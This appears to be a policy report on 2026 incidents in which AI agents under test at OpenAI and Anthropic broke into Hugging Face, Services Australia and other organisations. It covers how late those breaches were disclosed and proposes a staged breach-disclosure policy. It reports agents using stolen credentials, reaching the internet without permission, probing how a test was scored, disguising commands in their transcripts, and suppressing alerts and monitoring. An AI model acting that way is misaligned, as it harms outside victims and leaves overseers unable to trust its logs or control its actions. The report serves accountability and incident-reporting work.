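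### The reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic poorly protected against state hackers stealing model weights and sensitive research. Two people familiar with the matter said the companies were at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. That would leave them exposed to many foreign intelligence agencies and possibly to some criminal gangs and insiders. Reuters could not verify the report.

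Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave the same assessment on the record. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her saying that neither is "even fully" at level 3. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission is stronger evidence about Anthropic's security than the anonymous ratings, because the company had little to gain from making it.

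The reviews are consistent with what Hacktron and Cathedral found. Small teams got into both companies' internal systems but did not reach model weights, which companies can guard more closely than ordinary office software. The researchers stopped early, so their work does not establish how much further a spy could have gone.

In response to the report, OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that more investment was needed and that defending models against states required cooperation with government. It also said, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, that its steps so far included delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, moving dozens of employees to security work and tightening restrictions on the computers its developers use. Outsiders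 can't yet tell how much these steps have improved its defences.

The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that cannot stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing its models may also fail to detect the theft.

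## Case reports: attacks on outsiders by AI models under test

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI models they were testing had broken into the computers of other organisations, which had not agreed to take part in any test.

Lawmakers placed the duty to notify on the organisation that loses data, since nobody expects an intruder to report itself. They did not plan for an intruder that is an AI model under test. In that case the developer often has the best evidence, because it keeps transcripts of what the model did, while the victim may have noticed nothing. If the developer doesn't read the transcripts, or reads them and doesn't report the breach, it may never become public.

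State AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the largest of these attacks. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from what developers, victims and officials chose to disclose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to go public, announcing on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had stopped an intrusion earlier that week. An AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement. It did not know which model the system used, but thought someone might have bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or used one that anyone can download.

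The next day, OpenAI, not yet knowing that the intruders were its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether they had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and warned Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

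In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily be read to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. But according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, Hugging Face had detected the attack days before OpenAI's alert, which concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not connect that activity to the attack until July 20. Given the server name, Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI even if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

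On August 26, two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to a hacking test, but the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

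| Date | Account | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI agent system had broken in; its owner was unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI's announcement | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a hacking test |
| July 28 | OpenAI's update | The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | Agents had reached the internet without permission in May; in July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories |
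| August 26 | METR and Redwood's investigation | About 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of its models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

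The investigators' scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check it. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of when the company noticed and how well it responded.

### The warnings before the attack

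By OpenAI's own account, it saw problems weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed some of the flaws and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

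OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise that the message board existed or mattered. One team had noticed the problem in May, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it. A company's detection rate therefore depends on its internal communication as well as its monitoring tools.

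Some of the May activity had already affected outsiders. On May 26, agents found the credentials of six Hugging Face users exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

A duty to report near misses might have helped, depending on which event triggered it. If OpenAI had had ten days to report, as American pilots do, a report on the July 5 incident would have been due on July 15, after the attack was over. A report on the May 26 events would have been due on June 5, five weeks before the attack. Writing that report would probably have required somebody to explain the message board to senior security staff.

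### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own tests on July 23 for incidents it had missed. It suspended all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. It notified the three victims and its testing contractor, Irregular, on July 27, although it had trouble reaching one of the victims. It disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

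In the most serious incident, a model stole credentials and got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's network. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

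The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The victims had not detected the intrusions either. An outsider who compared the two developers on July 22 would have seen a major attack by OpenAI's models and nothing comparable from Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic had not yet looked for such incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real system. BTW Media warns against treating this as a rate of one incident in every 47,000 runs, because the runs involved different models, tests and opportunities to reach the internet, and four of the six break-ins hit the same company.

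The search also covered only cybersecurity tests, but a model can break into a system during other work, as an OpenAI model did in Australia while researching medical spending. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had also reviewed its transcripts for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

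Anthropic could probably have kept its three incidents secret, since the victims hadn't noticed them. But OpenAI's announcement had made secrecy riskier, because people now knew that models could escape from tests and had a reason to ask every developer whether it had checked. Disclosure also gave Anthropic a chance to look better than its rival, and it ended its post with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

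One disclosure prompted another, which is encouraging, but this is a single example. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Other evidence suggested that the problem was wider. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Google's Gemini had also hacked several systems by guessing login details.

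### Anthropic's stock-market filing

Anthropic again described such incidents in October, in its filing to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, four models gained access to outside systems during sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model was stuck on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed one person's personal data.

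NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated story, calls these failures previously undisclosed, which is probably only partly right. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* gives the cause stated in the filing, that an outside partner's tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic gave the same cause for the three incidents in July.

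But the July post named three models and the filing counts four. The post also does not mention changed settings or an individual's personal data. The most likely explanation is that the filing combines the July incidents with at least one that Anthropic found later, but Anthropic may have reclassified the models or left details out of the July post. The press accounts of the filing give no dates or model names for the incidents, so outsiders cannot match the two lists with confidence and could reasonably count three, four or seven incidents.

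Investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of such a filing, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be thorough. At about the same time, it also voluntarily disclosed a much smaller incident. NDTV reports that Claude had bypassed a paywall, without human authorisation, to read total voter counts for the state of Georgia.

### The testing contractor

All three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but they did. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review, and Anthropic said either could have caught the problem by checking the connections or reading the logs.

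Irregular works for more than one developer. OpenAI has also had one incident involving Irregular and another involving the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described both as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear what a contractor must do when it discovers such a breach. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report, but a company that only tests models is not a frontier developer. The contractor's agreement with a developer may require it to tell that developer, but these agreements are rarely public. The contractor may also be unable to warn other clients, whose tests could have the same fault, without breaking a promise of confidentiality to the first.

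In this case, the developer found the problem and told the contractor, the victims and the public. If the contractor, Irregular, had found it first, the victims might have had to wait while the two companies decided who should call them. A contractor also has a commercial reason to stay silent, because it sells developers its ability to run these tests safely.

### Services Australia

OpenAI handled its next disclosure worse. Early on June 19, Australian time, one of its unreleased models was researching government spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then broke into a website that the government agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

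OpenAI found this breach in the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public about security flaws.
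- On September 11, staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On September 15, they confirmed that the flaw was real.

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. In messages from the time, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

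The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for the first 54 days. It then took 29 days to tell the victim, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. The government's delay is easier to defend because it had to confirm the flaw and begin repairs.

Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* indicates that OpenAI notified the agency after verifying what the model had accessed. Verification takes time, especially in a review of billions of runs, but the notification email was inaccurate even after the extra weeks. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. It later said in an apology, excerpted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the model had retrieved credentials along with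 internal files and statistics.

The email also described the problem as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for outside researchers to report flaws. It did say a model had used the flaw, so OpenAI was not hiding the breach as Uber had. But an email in that inbox looks routine, and a phone call to Australia's national cybersecurity agency would have been harder to miss.

OpenAI apologised on September 28 and listed four Australian organisations whose websites its models had accessed. The cases varied widely:

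| Organisation | What OpenAI said its models did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Broke in, ran commands, took internal files and credentials, and wrote files |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed key to retrieve settings and survey statistics; it is unclear whether these were meant to be public |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used a public tool that also returned technical settings and logs |
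| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Collected apparently public statistics; attempts to bypass access controls failed |

The first was clearly a breach, the last was at most a near miss, and the two in between are debatable. OpenAI says that its models did not access individual medical or crime records at any of the four. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had notified a sixth Australian government site by October, and that OpenAI said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

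At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also reports that OpenAI now intends to notify victims immediately and is reviewing tests back to November 2025. The change is sensible because a victim can start searching its own logs before all the details are known.

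### California's lawsuit

American officials also wanted more information than OpenAI had published. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California also issued a subpoena in October.

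On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking a general law against unfair business practices by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. The complaint alleges that on more than 80 occasions OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

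IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Australian cases show how much such incidents can differ, and press accounts of the complaint do not give the number of the 80 that harmed anyone. The total can't be used to rank OpenAI against other developers, because none of them has published a comparable count, and a developer that never reviewed its old tests would have a total of zero.

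OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. It said it had worked extensively and transparently on the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. OpenAI had published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but the total of more than 80 became widely known through the lawsuit. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that the true extent of the violations is still unknown. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

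California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than OpenAI reportedly spends on its review in a day. But the court could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make the company give up profits from any misconduct.

OpenAI searched for incidents and reported them to the state, which is now using the total against it. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to search. That would be risky, because a victim could find the breach first and ask why the developer had not looked. Legal protection for prompt reports, which Australia is expected to offer, would weaken the incentive not to search.

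### Who noticed first

The three sets of attacks came to light in different ways.

| Attack | First access | Developer found its models responsible | Victim found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | Detected the attack itself, before July 16 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models on three organisations | April, in the earliest case | July 24 | From July 27, from Anthropic | July 30, from Anthropic |
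| OpenAI's model on Services Australia | June 19 | By August 12 | September 11, from OpenAI's email | September 24, from the prime minister |

Only Hugging Face is known to have detected an intrusion without the developer's help. It is a technology company that uses AI to monitor its systems, and few victims will be as well prepared. Without its disclosure, OpenAI might have treated the July 19 alert as an internal problem for longer. Anthropic would then have had less reason to begin its review, and OpenAI might not have searched the older records that led it to the Australian breach.

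Victims notice few of these attacks, so finding them depends heavily on developers searching their own records, which may not be reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as different ones. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A developer that searches only its models' transcripts could therefore miss a hidden attack, and would be more likely to find one if it also checked network records that the models could not change.

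## Published policies: what developers promise and what a full policy would cover

OpenAI and Anthropic decided whom to tell about their models' break-ins only after finding them, and OpenAI changed its approach after it was slow to warn Australia. A developer with a disclosure policy decides whom to tell before it knows how embarrassing a breach will be. The evidence on five leading developers, some of it a year old, includes no promise to tell the public about breaches that don't involve personal data.

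### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, comes closest to promising to disclose breaches in a clause about violations of the policy itself. If Anthropic confirms a violation and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board and "may provide public notice", which leaves public disclosure up to the company. The clause does not cover a theft that happens while Anthropic is following all its own rules.

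Anthropic also promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss noteworthy cases where its protections differed from those it had described. For example, if it had said that two people must approve any copying of model weights, and an engineer switched that control off for a week, the next report should mention it. But if a spy got around the control through an unknown flaw, Anthropic could argue that the control was in place as described, so there was no deviation to report. The reports must also discuss how well the protections work, which would be hard to do honestly after a theft without mentioning it, but Anthropic has not promised to do so. It can also remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must disclose that it has removed something.

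Anthropic has stronger plans for when its models can automate most AI research. It would then log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats and other problems, and publish "noteworthy findings" for an outside expert to review. Those findings could include breaches, but Anthropic would decide which were noteworthy. Anthropic says its separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents, though a company can respond to an incident without disclosing it.

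The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at all five developers and found none. The institute is a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. For the other four, it recorded these related statements and practices:

| Developer | Nearest statement or practice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Told the institute that it has formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalation |
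| Google DeepMind | If a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information" with governments |
| Meta | Publishes quarterly reports on its platforms, but none on its most advanced AI models |
| xAI | Aims for "public transparency" about its risk management policies |

None of these is a promise to disclose a breach. But the search dates from November 2025, and a developer could have added such a promise since, particularly as SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. The institute also listed eight reports that OpenAI had published since February 2024, but these are about people misusing its products, not breaches of its systems.

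Safety frameworks tend to focus on preventing theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve developers' frameworks, lists measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights as a common element. A promise to protect weights does not by itself commit a developer to disclosing their theft.

The firmest written commitment is the EU's Code of Practice, which every one of the five developers except Meta has signed. Signatories must report stolen weights to officials, look for serious incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents, and keep the records for at least five years. The Code does not require them to tell the public about incidents.

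Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the US government require developers to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody has been hurt. This would close the main gap in California's law. The agency receiving the reports would keep them confidential but share them with other federal agencies and national laboratories. The proposal would not cover stolen training methods, source code or internal discussions, so OpenAI would still not have had to report the 2023 theft. It also would not cover the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, unless someone had copied the weights, and it probably would not cover the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

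### Why a vulnerability disclosure policy is a different promise

A vulnerability disclosure policy tells researchers how to report security flaws to a company, though readers could easily mistake it for a promise to reveal breaches. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied these policies at 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines, and in the standard file that some websites use to tell researchers where to report flaws.

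They found 168 documents, some of which were only an email address and a few lines of text. Two of the researchers separately classified the same 100 passages about AI and largely agreed, which suggests their categories were clear.

| What the company published | Share of the 264 companies |
|---|---|
| No way to report a flaw | 36% |
| A policy that mentions AI flaws or products | 18% |
| A policy that mentions only traditional software flaws | 24% |
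| A way to report flaws, but no clear account of which ones | 22% |

The companies that make AI models did better than these averages. Only 8% had no channel for reporting flaws, and 48% mentioned AI. The overall figure of 36% without a reporting channel is a poor guide to frontier developers, because it is much higher than it would be without companies that sell data science tools, 68% of which had no channel.

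Companies invited reports about some flaws more often than others. Ten policies mentioned model extraction (copying a model), and nine of them invited reports about it. Eleven mentioned jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), but only three invited reports. Piao and colleagues suggest that extraction is usually included because the company's own intellectual property is at risk. Inviting reports about such a flaw does not commit a company to telling anyone if a thief has already used it.

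Under these policies, outsiders give information to the company. The company may promise to reply, to pay, or not to sue a researcher who follows the rules. OpenAI met its obligations to the Hacktron researchers by paying them and fixing the flaws, but the researchers, rather than OpenAI, told the public.

Even other developers may not hear about a reported flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default. A researcher who finds a trick that works on several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to several recipients. A developer could also use it to warn others about its own breaches.

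### What a full policy should cover

A full disclosure policy should start by listing the assets it covers. Besides personal data, the list should include model weights, unreleased models, training methods, source code, internal technical discussions, credentials, evaluation environments and customers' prompts. Under such a policy, OpenAI's executives could not have justified their silence in 2023 by saying that no customer data was involved. The policy should also cover tampering.

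The deadlines should start when anyone in the company has good reason to believe that a person or an AI system has gained unauthorised access to a listed asset. The company should not wait for proof of copying or harm, because it may never find any. Microsoft, for example, had no logs that showed how hackers obtained its signing key. The company also should not wait for executives to meet. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Services Australia breach at least 29 days before OpenAI told the agency.

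Serious breaches need their own public notice. A breach would be serious if it may have caused one of the serious losses in the near-miss threshold, such as stolen weights or a break-in at another organisation. If the company cannot rule out such a loss within 30 days, it should treat the breach as serious. It could list other breaches briefly once a quarter.

The policy must state that a break-in by the developer's own model counts as an incident, even during a test. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, says that Anthropic does not describe its July incidents as conventional cyberattacks or data breaches, and points out that they happened during controlled testing. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but another developer could use the same distinction to decide that a policy on "data breaches"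 did not apply.

Contractors need duties that match the developer's. A developer's contracts should require testing companies and other suppliers to report a breach to the developer within 24 hours. The contracts should also let a contractor warn victims directly, and warn its other clients about a shared fault without naming the developer, because a confidentiality agreement might otherwise prevent these warnings.

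Invited researchers are a special case, because a company that announced every flaw they found might stop inviting them. If they reach an asset on the list, the company should fix the flaw first and publish a summary within 90 days. It should also say whether it searched its logs for anyone else who had used the flaw.

When only one safeguard or luck prevented a serious loss, developers should report the near miss to a confidential body rather than directly to the public. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI developer when they wrote a guide to the subject. They cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts on AI safety and governance, in which 96% agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to suitable government bodies and to one another. The question did not cover telling the public, so the survey is not evidence that experts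 want every near miss published.

### Who should hear, and when

In staged disclosure, a company tells different people different things at different times. It first tells those who can limit the damage, before it knows the cause.

| Stage | Who hears | Deadline | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | People and organisations at risk | 24 hours after the company identifies them | What happened, what to check and whom to call |
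| Official report | Police and the responsible agency | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Assets, dates and technical evidence |
| Alert | Other developers and suppliers with the same weakness | 72 hours after the company identifies the weakness | The weakness and signs of an attack |
| Public notice | Everyone | 30 days after a reasonable belief | The kind of asset, key dates and what remains unknown |
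| Full account | Everyone, with a more detailed version for officials | 90 days after the public notice | Causes, effects and repairs |

These deadlines are judgements, but companies have shown they are achievable. Google, Microsoft and Okta made their first public statements within 30 days of learning about their breaches. Cloudflare published a full account in 70 days, and OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after its first announcement. The 72-hour limit matches New York's, so a developer could send much the same report to several authorities.

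The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. The early stages therefore require only facts the company has. The Forum also recommends that companies test their procedures and get to know outside contacts before an incident. A policy should name those contacts so that an urgent warning does not sit in a general inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

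It also matters which agency receives a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting achieves little if the information stays in a state agency with limited authority. The police can pursue a thief, but a national cybersecurity agency is better placed to warn the owners of other systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal partly written at Google DeepMind, would have developers tell governments how they build their models, and report safety incidents and near misses to other developers and independent experts as well. The recipients would need to be able to keep secrets and understand the technical evidence, and a company should check that an agency can do both before explaining to it how someone nearly stole the company's weights.

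### What a full account should contain

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not answer after the Hugging Face attack. With some additions, they make a good minimum for a full account of any serious breach:

1. When did the access begin, and when did the company detect it, stop it and warn those affected?
2. Who detected it, and did the company's own monitoring work?
3. What did the intruder reach, what can the company rule out, and how far back do its logs go?
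4. Had anything similar happened before?
5. Is any harm continuing, and what does the company still not know?
6. What has the company changed to prevent a repeat?

The question about earlier incidents would have been especially useful in July, because OpenAI did not publish its technical report, which described the warning signs from May, until late August.

If the intruder was the developer's own model, readers also need to know how secure the test environment was, what task and incentives the model had, which of the usual safeguards were off, and how hard the model was to stop. A model that breaks out of a secure environment without encouragement is more alarming than one that was told to hack and used an open connection. The company should also explain when and under what conditions it will resume testing.

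*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company should record about an AI agent in a security incident, based on work with 23 experts. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools it used, the accounts it acted through, and who gave it the task. The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, but it suggests that the same list could be used for incidents that agents cause, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

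The list usefully separates the freedom an agent had by design from the freedom it had in practice. If the design required an employee to approve every command, but the employee approved 500 in an hour without reading them, a report that mentioned only the approval rule would be misleading.

A developer should keep much more information about an incident than it publishes. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence that investigators need from the information that belongs in a report, since complete logs may contain personal data, trade secrets or working passwords. A developer could disclose that an agent used a stolen password on three servers without revealing the password. Their list is preliminary, and they leave open how much of it should be compulsory.

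After the first notice, the company should post an update every four weeks until it has finished investigating. If it learns that an important statement was wrong, it should publish a correction within seven days, in the same place as the original, and leave the old wording visible. Microsoft left its theory about the stolen key uncorrected for months, which this rule would have prohibited.

### Reviews, decisions and delays

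A policy should require the company to search its old records within 30 days whenever another developer discloses a new kind of breach. The company would then publish which records it searched, the dates and kinds of work they covered, and what it found, even if it found nothing. Anthropic's July review shows that a company can do this quickly.

Such reviews are possible only if the records still exist. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a slow attack. By October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, and six months of logs would have covered only about half that period. Two years would be a safer minimum for tests of advanced models, although storing that much material is expensive and gives thieves another target.

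One named security officer should decide whether an event meets the policy's definitions. Lawyers and communications staff could correct the officer's facts but not veto disclosure. The officer would record the reason for each decision against disclosure, and the board would see these decisions every quarter. Employees should be able to challenge a decision anonymously, without going through their own managers.

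An outside auditor should compare an AI developer's public notices with its internal incident records each year. This would show whether the developer had disclosed the breaches it noticed, but not how many it had missed. Anthropic already has some of what this requires, including anonymous reporting by staff and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. But it has not promised to disclose breaches, so the reviewer cannot check whether it keeps such a promise.

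A developer should delay a public notice only if the police or a security agency requests the delay in writing, or if other attackers could still exploit a flaw. An unfinished investigation, a new product or a planned sale of shares should not justify a delay.

Every delay in public disclosure needs an end date. A delay requested by a government agency should end after 30 days unless the agency renews the request in writing. A delay to fix a security flaw should end when the fix is ready, or after 90 days at most. After 180 days, the company should at least announce that a breach happened and explain why it waited, unless a law or court order forbids it. During any delay, the company should still warn people at risk on time, because they can protect themselves without telling anyone else.

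### Testing the draft on two cases

The exact date when OpenAI discovered the 2023 intrusion is not public, but executives told staff about it that April. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report the theft to the FBI within 72 hours of discovering it, whatever it believed about the hacker. Unless it had grounds for delay, it would also have had to notify the public by the end of May 2023, about 13 months before the New York Times story.

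OpenAI could have published a short notice saying that someone had copied internal discussions about the design of its technology, that it had found no sign of the intruder reaching the systems where it kept its models, and that it was still working out whether the discussions contained important training methods. A full account would have followed by the end of August. Its dates might have settled the later disagreement about whether the theft happened before or after Leopold Aschenbrenner joined the company, though it would not have described the training methods.

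Reporting the breach to the FBI would have mattered more than telling the public, but a public notice would have given customers and officials another year to ask whether OpenAI was improving its security.

Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure came close to what the draft would require. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday, July 24, and notified the victims on Monday, but the draft would have required a warning by Saturday. Anthropic could have asked a national cybersecurity agency to warn the victim that was hard to reach. It published its notice on July 30, which was 24 days before the draft's deadline for public notice.

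The draft would then have required Anthropic to give a full account by October 28 and to explain whether the four models in its stock-market filing included one from a further incident. It would also have given Anthropic's contractor, Irregular, a clear right to warn other clients whose tests might have the same fault.

No policy clause could have made Anthropic disclose the earliest break-in in April, because nobody at the company noticed it until July. The requirement for a retrospective review would have applied only after OpenAI's announcement on July 21, and Anthropic began its review two days later without being required to.

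### Objections to public disclosure

Disclosure can help attackers, for example by pointing them to a flaw before customers have fixed it. Staged disclosure largely addresses this problem, because the people who need to make repairs hear first and the public notice can wait for a fix. But Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could still break into a company to force it to publish a revealing report, or could design an attack that the reporting rules do not cover. Publishing only the kind of asset and the general type of failure reduces the first risk, while auditors would have to look for attacks that fall outside the rules.

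Publishing notices in stages does little to prevent lawsuits. A customer's lawyer can use a notice published on day 30 as easily as one published on day one, and California is using OpenAI's own count of incidents against it. A company can avoid guessing about blame in its early notices, but it cannot make itself immune. Lawmakers could offer some protection for prompt reports. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which require people to report certain events but protect them from punishment for doing so. Staying silent also carries legal risks, and Uber's former security chief was convicted for concealing a breach.

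Trade secrets are a better reason for leaving details out of a breach report than for not disclosing the breach at all. "Someone copied documents about how we train our models" tells a rival very little, whereas a description of the documents might tell it a lot. Anthropic marks what it has removed from its Risk Reports and briefly explains why, and the same approach would work for breach reports. But a company could call almost anything about a theft of model weights a trade secret, so an independent reviewer should see the full report and say publicly whether the omissions were fair.

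Combining several companies' reports protects secrets less than it seems to. If an official summary lists two reported thefts of model weights in a year, a developer that reported one of them knows that a rival suffered the other. It has so few rivals that it may be able to guess which one, though the public would still not know either company's name.

Too many warnings could lead people to ignore them all. Under the draft, the company would limit this by sending individual warnings only to those at risk and giving only serious breaches their own public notice. Disclosing a breach in stages could still make the problem worse, since one breach might produce a warning, a notice, several updates and a final account. The company should keep the public updates on a single page and email customers again only if they need to do something new, such as change a password.

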